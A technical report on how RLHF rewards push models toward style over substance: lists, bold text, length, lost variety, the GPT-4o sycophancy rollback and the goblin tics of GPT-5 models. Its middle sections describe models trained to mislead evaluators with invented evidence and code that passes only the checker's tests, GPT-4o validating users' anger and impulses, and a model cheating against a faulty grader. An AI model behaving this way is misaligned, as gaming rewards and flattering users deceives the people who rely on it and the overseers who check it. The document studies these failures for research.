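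The penalty does little to prevent this because the reference model already writes many lists. Going from an even split to only lists raises the average reward by 0.32 and produces a divergence of only log 2, or 0.69. At β = 0.1, the penalty for this divergence is 0.07 points. At β = 0.5, it would be 0.35 points, slightly more than the gain, so the optimum is 78 percent lists.

A developer could raise β further, but that would also limit improvements in substance. At β = 1, the probability of a correct answer that scores one point more than a wrong one rises only from 50 to 73 percent.

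The list can displace a better paragraph. Suppose the paragraph's content is worth 0.4 points more, so that labellers would choose it 60 percent of the time if both answers had the same format. The list's bonus still puts it 0.24 points ahead, and at β = 0.1 the optimal policy writes the list 92 percent of the time.

These figures assume that the reward model has learned a bonus of exactly 0.64 and that training reaches the optimum. The 65.5 percent comes from ordinary pairs, in which the structured answers may also have had better content, so the right bonus for structure alone could be smaller. A reward model that is bad at judging content may learn a larger bonus. Training also stops after a limited number of updates, which may leave the policy well short of the optimum. The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every score is equivalent to halving β.

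### How training methods differ

PPO (proximal policy optimization), the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, trains the policy on answers it has just written and makes those with a higher reward than expected more probable. As the policy writes more lists, it also becomes more likely to produce longer lists or heavier formatting, which were rare in the reference model's answers.

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) compares several answers to the same request. In its original form, it subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two lists and two paragraphs differ only in format, the lists get a value of +1 and the paragraphs −1 whether the bonus for a list is 0.64 or 0.01, so a slight preference has as much effect as a strong one.

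DPO has the same optimum as RLHF when its labels are the labellers' own choices. But developers often sample several answers from the policy, score them with a reward model, and label the best as preferred and the worst as rejected. If the answers differ only in format, the list is always labelled as preferred, even though people preferred it only 65.5 percent of the time. The DPO loss then keeps falling as the list becomes more probable, and nothing in the data limits how probable it becomes. In online DPO, developers repeat this process with new answers from the updated policy.

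In best-of-*n* sampling, which involves no training, the model writes *n* answers and a program returns the one with the highest score. In the list example, the size of the bonus again makes no difference. A user gets a paragraph only if all *n* answers are paragraphs, so with four answers the share of lists rises from 50 to 94 percent.

DPO seems to change the beginning of an answer most. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, compared a DPO-trained model with its reference model and found the largest differences in the early tokens. They also trained a small reward model on only the first 40 percent of each answer in Skywork's data. It scored 76.4 percent on RewardBench, compared with 75.9 percent for a model trained on the full answers. A model trained on only the first quarter of each answer still scored 69.9 percent.

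The early tokens of an answer often set its format, but they can also contain its substance. In the study's example, a user asks whether 9.9 or 9.11 is bigger, and the first sentence of each answer already shows whether that answer is correct.

### Reward gained through length

By 2023, researchers had often noticed that models wrote longer answers after RLHF, but most had treated this as a side effect of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the increase in reward came from length. They trained Llama-7B models on three datasets. WebGPT contains human comparisons of long answers to general questions. Stack contains answers to technical questions, ranked by votes on Stack Exchange. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both the good answers and the deliberately bad ones.

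The researchers grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared the average reward before and after PPO within each group. Longer answers can explain very little of the gain within a group. They then averaged these gains, giving more weight to groups with more answers, and divided the result by the total gain.

For example, suppose PPO raises the average score of 100-token answers from 0 to 0.1 and that of 200-token answers from 0.8 to 0.9. If nearly all answers also grow from 100 to 200 tokens, the average reward rises by about 0.9, but only 0.1 of that comes from higher scores at the same length. The table shows the actual results.

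| Dataset | Average tokens before PPO | Average tokens after PPO | Total reward gain | Share gained at fixed length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 0.82 | 2% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 0.89 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 0.94 | 27% |

The figure for WebGPT is uncertain because few answers before training were as long as those after it. Tripling the KL penalty kept the answers shorter and made the comparison fairer, but the share was still only 15 percent. On Stack, answers were already close to the length limit before training, so the policy could gain little by making them longer.

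The longer answer had won only 55.7 percent of the WebGPT comparisons, which would justify a reward bonus of about 0.23 points for the longer answer. But when the reward model scored eight answers to the same question, the scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length. The reward model had learned little besides length, and it correctly predicted only 61.5 percent of choices. Its most confident predictions, whether right or wrong, mostly favoured the longer answer. So the reward model had probably exaggerated the preference for length before the policy was trained on it.

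Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only length:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

The reward is highest when an answer has the target length *L*, set between 120 and 250 tokens. Simulated annotators based on OpenAI's models compared the model's answers after PPO with its answers before. The table gives the win rates, and those for choosing the longest of eight answers from the original model.

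| Dataset | PPO with a reward model | PPO with length as the only reward | Longest of eight answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 52% |

Training on length alone worked about as well as training on a reward model. A preference for long answers among the annotators could explain only part of this, because on WebGPT and RLCD the longest of eight answers did worse than the length-trained policy's answers despite being longer on average. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to add description to make its answers longer. When they removed the penalty, the length-trained policy won only 53 percent of comparisons on WebGPT and 51 percent on RLCD. Training for length may therefore have improved the content somewhat, even though the reward measured only length.

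A stronger KL penalty was a poor remedy. Tripling it cut WebGPT answers from 230 to 120 tokens but made RLCD answers slightly longer, and the annotators preferred standard PPO on all three datasets. Balancing the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often worked well on one dataset, Stack, where the policy averaged only 148 tokens per answer and won 57 percent of comparisons with standard PPO. On RLCD, the policy trained on balanced data won 44 percent.

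### From a few hundred pairs to a habit

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) deliberately added a preference for a format to the training data and traced it through to the policy. They started with pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset rated by GPT-4, and removed every pair containing the format. They then added a small number of pairs in which the preferred answer had a list or bold text and the rejected answer was the same except for that formatting.

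The researchers trained reward models on these mixtures and tested each format on 200 pairs of answers that differed only in whether they used it. The table shows how often the formatted version scored higher.

| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Lists | Bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

The full dataset had 71,600 pairs before the researchers removed any for their format, so 0.14 percent is at most about 100 pairs, and 0.70 percent at most about 500. So few were enough partly because the pairs differed only in format and nothing in the rest of the data contradicted them. An ordinary dataset contains formatted answers that were rejected, which would weaken the effect.

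For the main experiments on policies, the team used a reward model trained with 0.7 percent bold pairs and 1.4 percent list pairs. They first tried best-of-n sampling with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. As *n* grew, the share of answers with bold text rose from 42.8 to 51.9 percent and the share with lists from 57.1 to 64.4 percent. These increases are far smaller than in the theoretical example, probably because a model's answers to the same request tend to have similar formats and differ in content. Both formats also became more common with the reward model trained without the added pairs.

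The researchers then trained a Llama-3-8B model that had only been through SFT and hardly ever used bold text. The table gives percentages for formatting, AlpacaEval's length-corrected win rate, and scores on the school maths test GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval.

| Training | Bold | Lists | AlpacaEval | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.4 | 27.0 | 10.2 | 76.9 | 63.4 |
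| Offline DPO | 4.2 | 44.8 | 21.4 | 79.4 | 63.4 |
| Online DPO, three rounds | 26.9 | 55.6 | 33.1 | 80.5 | 62.8 |
| PPO | 22.7 | 46.9 | 28.8 | 73.6 | 64.0 |

Online DPO led to much more bold text than offline DPO, although both used the reward model equally often. After its first round, with 20,000 requests, the online policy used about as much formatting as the offline policy did after 60,000. Two more rounds of training on its own answers increased its use of formatting further.

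Preference data without the added pairs was apparently enough to produce similar habits. Zhang and colleagues also tested two published models that other teams had trained from the same SFT model with different reward models. One used bold text in 41.5 percent of its answers and lists in 48.7 percent. The other used bold text in 7.9 percent and lists in 57.4 percent.

Online DPO tripled the AlpacaEval win rate but changed the maths and programming scores by only a few points. Some of the gain may come from formatting, because AlpacaEval corrects for length but not for bold text or lists, and its judge is a GPT-4 model. When the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo compare answers that differed only in bold text, the bolded version won 89.5 percent of the time, with ties counted as half.

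In one of their examples, GPT-4 judged two correct answers about the length of a building's shadow and preferred the more rigorous one until the researchers added bold text to the other. Still, GSM8K and HumanEval don't measure whether an explanation is clear, so the policy may also have become more helpful in ways these tests miss.

### The cost to variety

When training makes a favoured answer more probable, it makes other answers less probable. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to maximising expected reward. Without a penalty, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring answer, even if another scores only 0.01 points less. The KL penalty opposes this pressure but does not remove it, so its strength needs careful tuning.

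This is compatible with the proof in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof shows only that every answer the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero, and that probability can be very small. In the list example with β = 0.1, the model writes a paragraph in one answer out of 600, so most users would never see one.

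The penalty is weak here because it averages over the policy's own answers, so answers the policy no longer writes hardly affect it. At β = 0.1, the divergence in the list example is 0.68 and cannot exceed 0.69. Averaging over the reference model's answers instead gives a divergence of 2.5, which would grow without limit as the policy's probability of writing the paragraph approached zero.

*ARMOR* (2026) measured both divergences during reinforcement learning. As β increased, the penalised divergence fell quickly, but the other fell much more slowly. A developer who monitors only the penalised divergence could therefore miss a loss of variety.

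The loss of variety matters most for open-ended requests, such as one for ten different story ideas. Typicality bias in the preference labels adds to this loss, and some models have already lost most of their variety during SFT.

### Approval without correctness

A policy can also gain reward by making wrong answers more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested for this with questions about long passages and programming problems. For each question, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with PPO, using either a reward model specific to the task or a general one based on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests, because people checking code in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple ones.

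Evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage or ten minutes to judge each program. The table shows how often they accepted wrong answers before and after PPO, and how many percentage points their overall approval rose.

| Task and reward | Increase in approval | Wrong answers accepted before PPO | Wrong answers accepted after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
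| Passages, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. After PPO, the models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. In one case, the PPO-trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full tests, compared with 58.3 percent for the original model's program.

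Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that flaws in the set-up caused much of this effect. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them to fewer than 500 before giving them to the policy. GPT-4o classified 86 to 88 percent of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward model received no passage at all, so it could judge only how convincing an argument sounded. Wen and colleagues replied that these limits were deliberate, because human evaluators also have limited information.

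Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both models the full passages. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy now rose with the reward, from 49 to 72 percent. When they went back to the shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

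The new experiment covers only one of the three settings and has no human evaluators, so it doesn't show whether people would still accept more wrong answers. The programming experiment also has flaws, since the code shortened about a third of the problems. The critics would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. The original study is still evidence of what can happen when the reward doesn't depend on correctness, but it is a poor guide to how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading answers.

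### When substance improves

The rise from 49 to 72 percent is the clearest improvement in substance in these experiments, and it came from a general reward model based on human preferences. The reward model was given the full passage, so it could favour arguments that the passage supported. Some of the gain may have come from abilities Llama 3.1 already had. Its starting accuracy was no better than guessing between two options, and Chandna and colleagues attribute this mostly to limited SFT.

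Wen and colleagues also trained models using true correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate and, when wrong, misled evaluators much less often. The comparison suggests that PPO can improve substance when the reward depends on it.

The evidence is strongest for questions with a known answer, because researchers can measure the improvement without asking a judge which answer looks better. InstructGPT's gain on TruthfulQA after reinforcement learning is another example. But in the formatting experiments, online DPO raised the maths score only slightly and PPO lowered it. For advice, explanations and creative writing, the main evidence is win rates, and the people or models judging the answers may favour the same formatting that the reward model scores highly.

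## Tracing an unwanted habit to its cause: GPT-4o's flattery and the goblins of GPT-5

Researchers who deliberately add formatted answers to a dataset know where the resulting formatting came from, but the developer of a commercial assistant has to trace an unwanted habit back through many rewards and several stages of training. OpenAI has published accounts of two such investigations, one into an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and the other into why its GPT-5 models mentioned goblins increasingly often.

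### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the next year. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), for each update developers test many small changes separately and then combine them in one model. Reinforcement learning uses several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The weight of each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

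The April update changed the use of customer feedback, memory (what ChatGPT stores about a user from earlier conversations) and the freshness of the data. It also added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Like raters, users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably made the problem worse. Memory also increased sycophancy in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

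Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but such changes can still do harm when combined. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan, and the policy can give an honest answer or a flattering one. The original rewards score the honest answer 1 point higher, and each of three changes shifts that difference by 0.4 points in favour of the flattering answer. The table shows how the optimal policy behaves if the reference model gives both answers equally often and β, the strength of the penalty for drift, is 0.1.

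| Changes in the update | Honest answer's lead | Share of honest answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | Over 99.9% |
| Any one | 0.6 | 99.8% |
| Any two | 0.2 | 88% |
| All three | −0.2 | 12% |

These numbers are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published its real weights. In this example, a team that tested each change separately would find almost no flattery until it tested the combined model.

### Why OpenAI released it

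OpenAI's offline evaluations of the combined model, which used fixed sets of requests on maths, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time.

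The company released the update despite the testers' doubts because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of data OpenAI had just added as a reward. A model that had learned to win approval with flattery would therefore do well on both the test and the reward.

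Later experiments show why the other tests could also miss the problem. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews two relevant studies. In one, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models, including GPT-4o, to sound warmer. The models' scores on standard benchmarks stayed the same, but their error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and they endorsed false beliefs more often, particularly when the user expressed sadness. In the other, Cheng and colleagues ran experiments with 2,405 people and found that participants preferred assistants that validated them, even though the validating advice made them less willing to repair a conflict.

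OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation, to reduce the damage quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying", as Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*.

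OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, attributed the flattery to too much attention to short-term feedback, and the company promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account on May 2, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and could block a release over problems such as personality or deception, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more influence, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even minor updates.

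The rollback is good evidence that something in the update caused the flattery, but it doesn't show which change was responsible. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and reports no experiment in which it removed the changes one at a time.

Developer Tim Duffy soon released syco-bench, a public sycophancy test that VentureBeat covered in *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong*. A single developer could therefore build a basic test. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Adler asks what such tests would have shown if OpenAI had run them, and whether the problem had really gone away.

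Some users had also become attached to GPT-4o's manner. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that many complained when GPT-5 arrived in August 2025 with a different personality, and that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users. Thumbs-up data can be a poor guide to what helps people even when it reflects what they sincerely like.

### Counting goblins

The second investigation also started with complaints about tone. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users found ChatGPT oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked the model's answers for verbal tics, which Wu and colleagues define as recurrent expressions "only weakly tied to local communicative need". A safety researcher had noticed a few goblins and gremlins in the model's metaphors and asked the team to include those words in the check.

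OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. A word can become that much more common and still be rare, and OpenAI wasn't especially alarmed.

Mentions of goblins became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time the team split them by the personality that users had selected in ChatGPT. Each personality had its own system prompt, and the one for "Nerdy" described a playful and wise mentor who must "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of "goblin".

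From these figures, the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many goblins as other responses:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

OpenAI reasoned that a habit copied from a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. However, the split can't separate the effect of training from the effect of the prompt's instruction to use playful language. People who choose a nerdy assistant may also ask more questions about fantasy games.

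### Comparing answers to the same task

To see whether training had an effect, OpenAI examined answers the model wrote during reinforcement learning. With help from its coding assistant Codex, the team compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither, so differences in what users asked about couldn't explain the result.

One natural way to measure a reward's preference in a dataset is

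uplift = average over tasks of [mean reward with the word − mean reward without it]

Suppose two answers to a task mention goblins and score 0.7 and 0.9, while three others score 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The uplift for that task is the difference between the two groups' averages, 0.8 − 0.5, or 0.3. A positive average uplift across tasks means the reward tends to be higher for answers with the word.

In OpenAI's comparison, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring answers with the creature words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets. This figure doesn't show how large the preference was or how many datasets the team examined. The smallest number of datasets that fits is 21, with the words favoured in 16 of them. If the datasets were independent, a neutral reward would favour the words in 16 or more of the 21 by chance about 1.3 percent of the time.

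The comparison also doesn't show that the reward favoured the word "goblin" itself. Answers that mention goblins may be more playful throughout, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. Scoring the same answer twice, once with "a little goblin in the code" and once with "a little fault in the code", could separate these explanations, but OpenAI reports no such test. Either explanation would produce goblins, because reinforcement learning makes the whole high-scoring answer more probable, including any words that happen to come with the playful tone.

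### Beyond the Nerdy prompt

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but users without the prompt were seeing goblins too. OpenAI therefore tracked mentions of goblins during training with and without the prompt, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, mentions might triple in both cases, from 2 to 6 percent of answers with the prompt and from 0.02 to 0.06 percent without it.

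This can happen because the model uses the same parameters with every prompt. An adjustment that makes "goblin" more likely after one prompt may also make it more likely after others, unless training penalises the change there. OpenAI said the evidence "suggests" such a transfer. Another reward or a change in the data could also have raised both rates. A training run without the Nerdy reward would test the transfer more directly.

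Later training can spread the habit further, because developers often use a model's own answers as demonstrations for SFT. If these answers contain goblins, the model learns to write more of them. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin". OpenAI also classified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons found in the search as tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

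The effect can compound. Suppose reinforcement learning triples the share of answers that mention goblins from 0.1 to 0.3 percent. If those answers become demonstrations, the next model may start at 0.3 percent, and another tripling would bring it to 0.9 percent. The penalty for drifting from the reference model does little to prevent this, because the new reference model already has the habit. OpenAI hasn't published figures showing how much of the real increase came from this loop rather than directly from the reward.

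### Why GPT-5.5 still had goblins

GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause. Employees noticed the habit as soon as they began testing it in Codex, so the company added an instruction never to mention such creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

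OpenAI's four remedies acted at different points.

| Remedy | What it addressed | What it left |
|---|---|---|
| Retiring the Nerdy personality in March 2026 | The prompt behind most goblin mentions | The habit in the model's parameters |
| Removing the reward that favoured creature words | The incentive in later training | Habits that models had already learned |
| Filtering creature words from the training data | The loop through reused answers | Tics that nobody had listed |
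| Adding an instruction to Codex | GPT-5.5's answers in that product | Its answers elsewhere |

Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell when OpenAI retired the personality, but they rose with GPT-5.5, so removing the prompt was not enough. Filtering by word also needs care, because a filter that removed every mention of frogs would mostly remove appropriate ones. The instruction was the quickest remedy for a finished model, but it was easy to undo, and OpenAI published a command for running Codex without it.

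### What outsiders could check

Only OpenAI can inspect the rewards and training data in these cases, so outsiders can check the habits themselves but have to rely on OpenAI's account of the causes. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026), people had found and begun discussing the Codex instruction before OpenAI published its explanation on April 29, 2026.

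LM Arena, which runs Chatbot Arena, then plotted how often successive GPT models had used creature words in its own traffic. The forum post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes LM Arena staff confirming the pattern and adding that their site did not instruct GPT-5.5 to avoid mentioning gremlins. The data and the staff's statement support OpenAI's claim about the habit but provide no evidence about the Nerdy reward.

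*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* also describes attempts to make the models mention goblins, with ten tries per prompt. When asked for a creature starting with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" all ten times, while GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" five times. GPT-5.5 also mentioned no goblins in ten answers about fantasy and adventure. The article presents these results as evidence against RLHF as the cause. Shortly afterwards, OpenAI reported that a reward was responsible.

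Ten attempts are too few to detect a rare habit. If a model mentions goblins in one of every 100 answers, ten answers will contain none about 90 percent of the time. Most of the prompts also asked for a single word, which leaves no room for a metaphor. A commenter who asked ChatGPT for a wry sense of humour reported that goblins appeared every other turn in one conversation. An investigator therefore needs many answers, generated under the conditions in which users noticed the habit.

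OpenAI doesn't explain why the reward favoured goblins, and nobody outside the company has established the reason. Before OpenAI's post, the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that a few raters had liked goblin imagery and that training had exaggerated their feedback. In the discussion thread *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, a commenter pointed out that engineers already talk about "gremlins in the machine" as shorthand for hidden and unpredictable faults. Both ideas are plausible, but neither has direct evidence.

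### A controlled test with smaller models

Open models make it easier to test whether a habit can spread beyond the prompt it was trained under. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted a language model to include "goblin" in its answers to a wide range of requests. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on these answers, training a separate copy of each model under each of 15 system prompts. They tested each copy under its own prompt and the other prompts.

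The table gives the percentage of answers mentioning goblins after training with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". The penalty discourages the model from changing how it answers when there is no system prompt.

| Model and training | Under the training prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary SFT | 56.0 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, with the penalty | 61.0 | 4.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary SFT | 60.1 | 50.5 |
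| Llama-3.1-8B, with the penalty | 64.0 | 6.1 |

The habit spread widely under ordinary SFT, but the penalty mostly confined it to the training prompt. The researchers attribute the spread to a default persona that influences the model's answers under every prompt. If the training prompt produces a persona close to the default, training changes what the two personas share. Across four behaviours, the researchers compared the model's internal activity under each prompt with its activity under the default. The further apart these were before training, the less the behaviour spread afterwards, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

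This theory predicts that a habit learned under an unusual persona will stay mostly within it. Goblins were 61.9 percentage points more common under a "playful mentor" prompt, which sounds much like OpenAI's Nerdy one, than under the other prompts. Taken alone, this result makes it harder to explain why the habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality.

Earlier training can change the outcome. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model on goblins first without a system prompt and then under a persona, the average gap for three personas fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. OpenAI's reuse of answers could have had a similar effect if the goblin examples in its SFT data came without the Nerdy prompt, but the company doesn't report whether they did.

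The goblin experiments used SFT, whereas the habit in OpenAI's models began with a reward. Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a faulty grader, under a prompt that described the model as a programmer. The trained model cheated in 49.8 percent of its answers under that prompt and in 53.6 percent under one that explicitly forbade cheating. A rewarded behaviour can therefore spread to prompts that differ greatly from the training prompt, though cheating on code may spread differently from a favourite metaphor.

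### A procedure for tracing a habit

OpenAI hasn't published as detailed a trace for GPT-4o's flattery. The steps of the goblin investigation suggest how a developer could carry one out.

1. Count the feature. A program can count goblins, but a person or an AI judge has to identify flattery. Wu and colleagues recommend two measures, the share of all responses that contain the pattern and the share in which it is also unwarranted. Deserved praise would count only toward the first. The old and new models should answer the same requests.

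2. Split the counts by condition. The developer could compare conversations with and without memory, or requests for personal advice and for facts. If flattery had increased only when memory was on, memory would be the first thing to investigate.

3. Compare answers within a task. The model writes many answers to one request, such as a request for an opinion on a business plan, and the judge separates the flattering ones from the rest.

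4. Score those answers under each reward separately. A total score could hide a thumbs-up reward that favours flattery if the primary reward opposes it. Multiplying each reward's preference by its weight shows how much it contributes, and counterfactual pairs can isolate the effect of the praise.

5. Search the training data. Flattering answers may remain among the demonstrations and preference pairs after the developer removes the reward that encouraged them. The search should include related habits, as OpenAI's did when it found raccoons and pigeons.

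These steps identify a likely cause. To confirm it, the developer can repeat the training without the suspected reward or data and check whether the habit still appears. Neither of OpenAI's accounts includes such a run. A full repeat would be expensive. A smaller model would be cheaper to train, but the habit might not spread the same way in it.

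## Correcting a reward that favours style

OpenAI could deal with the goblins by removing the reward that favoured them, but a developer can't simply remove a reward model that favours lists and long answers, because it also scores helpfulness. The developer can instead retrain the reward model on counterfactual pairs, adjust its scores, edit its internal activity, reweight its training data, or replace its overall score with a set of specific checks.

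### Length penalties and calibration

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount for every character or token in an answer:

corrected reward = r(x, y) − α × length(y)

If the length penalty α is 0.001 per character, an answer 1,000 characters longer than another has to score more than one point higher to win. A developer can add this penalty to any reward model without training, but the penalty per character is the same for a recipe as for a yes-or-no question.

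Huang and colleagues (2025) developed a calibration method that estimates the effect of length instead of assuming it. They treat each score as the sum of a quality score and a bonus that depends only on length. They estimate the bonus at a given length by fitting a regression to the scores of a collection of answers, giving more weight to answers of similar length, and then subtract it from the score. This method doesn't need training either, and the bonus can follow a curve instead of a straight line.

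*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* compares both corrections on RM-Bench, where the correct answer has the more elaborate style in easy cases and the plainer one in hard cases. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of two reward models.

| Reward model and correction | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX (7B), none | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 |
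| FsfairX, length penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 |
| FsfairX, calibration | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 |
| GRM (2B), none | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 |
| GRM, length penalty | 84.0 | 71.6 | 51.3 |
| GRM, calibration | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 |

The study treats the lower easy scores as a drawback, but even a perfect correction would lower them. Suppose a reward model adds one point for elaborate style, and that on three requests its score for the correct answer's content minus its score for the wrong answer's content is 2, 0.5 and −0.5. When the styles match, the model gets two of the three right. It gets all three right when only the correct answers receive the bonus, which is the easy case, and one right when only the wrong answers receive it. Without the bonus, it would get two right in every case, so its easy score would fall from three to two.

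A correction that removed only the bonus would therefore bring the easy and hard scores to the level of the normal one. Calibration nearly did this for GRM, but it overcorrected FsfairX, which now scores higher when the correct answer is written in a plain style.

The researchers then used GRM to label preference pairs and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on them with DPO. Compared with uncorrected scores, the length penalty shortened the trained model's answers by 28 percent and calibration shortened them by only 3 percent, although calibration had changed GRM's RM-Bench results far more. This may be because the estimated bonus depends on the answers in the collection.

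The penalty also lowered the model's AlpacaEval win rate from 47.5 to 40.2 percent, although its length-corrected win rate rose from 37.5 to 44.5 percent. This could be because the judge favours long answers or because the penalty removed some useful content.

### Why calibration can create a new bias

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) tested Huang's calibration on five reward models. Across all their AlpacaEval answers, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Best-of-*n* sampling, however, only compares answers to the same request. Within requests, the four newer models tended to give longer answers lower scores after calibration, and for three of them this correlation was stronger than the original one. On the school maths problems of GSM8K, all five models favoured longer answers after calibration, and the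 accuracy of the answers selected by one of them fell by 3.6 points.

Correcting a reward for length can create a preference for short answers. Suppose two answers to a simple question have 50 and 100 words and both score 1, while two answers to a request for an essay have 400 and 450 words and both score 3. The reward model has no preference for length within either request, but a straight line fitted to all four answers rises by 0.0056 points per word. Subtracting that line leaves the longer answer in each pair 0.28 points behind the shorter one.

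The calibration compares scores across requests, but the Bradley-Terry loss does not make scores for different requests comparable. A developer could avoid part of this problem by measuring the effect of length only among answers to the same request.

### Separating length and letting it vary

A developer who is willing to retrain the reward model can separate length from quality during training. Wang and colleagues describe ODIN, a 2024 method, as a reward model with two output heads that isolates the length component. The developer can then train the policy on the quality score. Besides the effort of retraining, the difficulty is that a longer answer may be better because it contains more, and a quality score uncorrelated with length would miss some of that improvement.

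Bu and colleagues (2025) instead let the weight of length depend on the context, as *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains. This suits a product that handles both quick questions and requests for detailed instructions. But it makes the correction harder to learn, because the reward model has to judge how long each response should be. According to *One Bias After Another*, Bu and colleagues observed that existing methods for removing length bias often overcorrect and hurt later performance.

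### Removing a direction inside the reward model

*One Bias After Another* tests a linear edit to a reward model's internal activations as a way to correct bias. The researchers looked for five biases in five reward models, an older one built on DeBERTa and four newer ones built on Llama or Qwen. They tried to remove four of the biases with the edit.

Just before a reward model produces its score, it represents the request and answer as a long list of numbers, *h*. To find the part of *h* that represents wordiness, the researchers collected pairs of correct answers to the same maths problem, one concise and one wordy. They subtracted the average *h* of the concise answers from that of the wordy ones and scaled the result to length one, which gives a direction *p*. The edit removes the part of *h* that lies along *p*:

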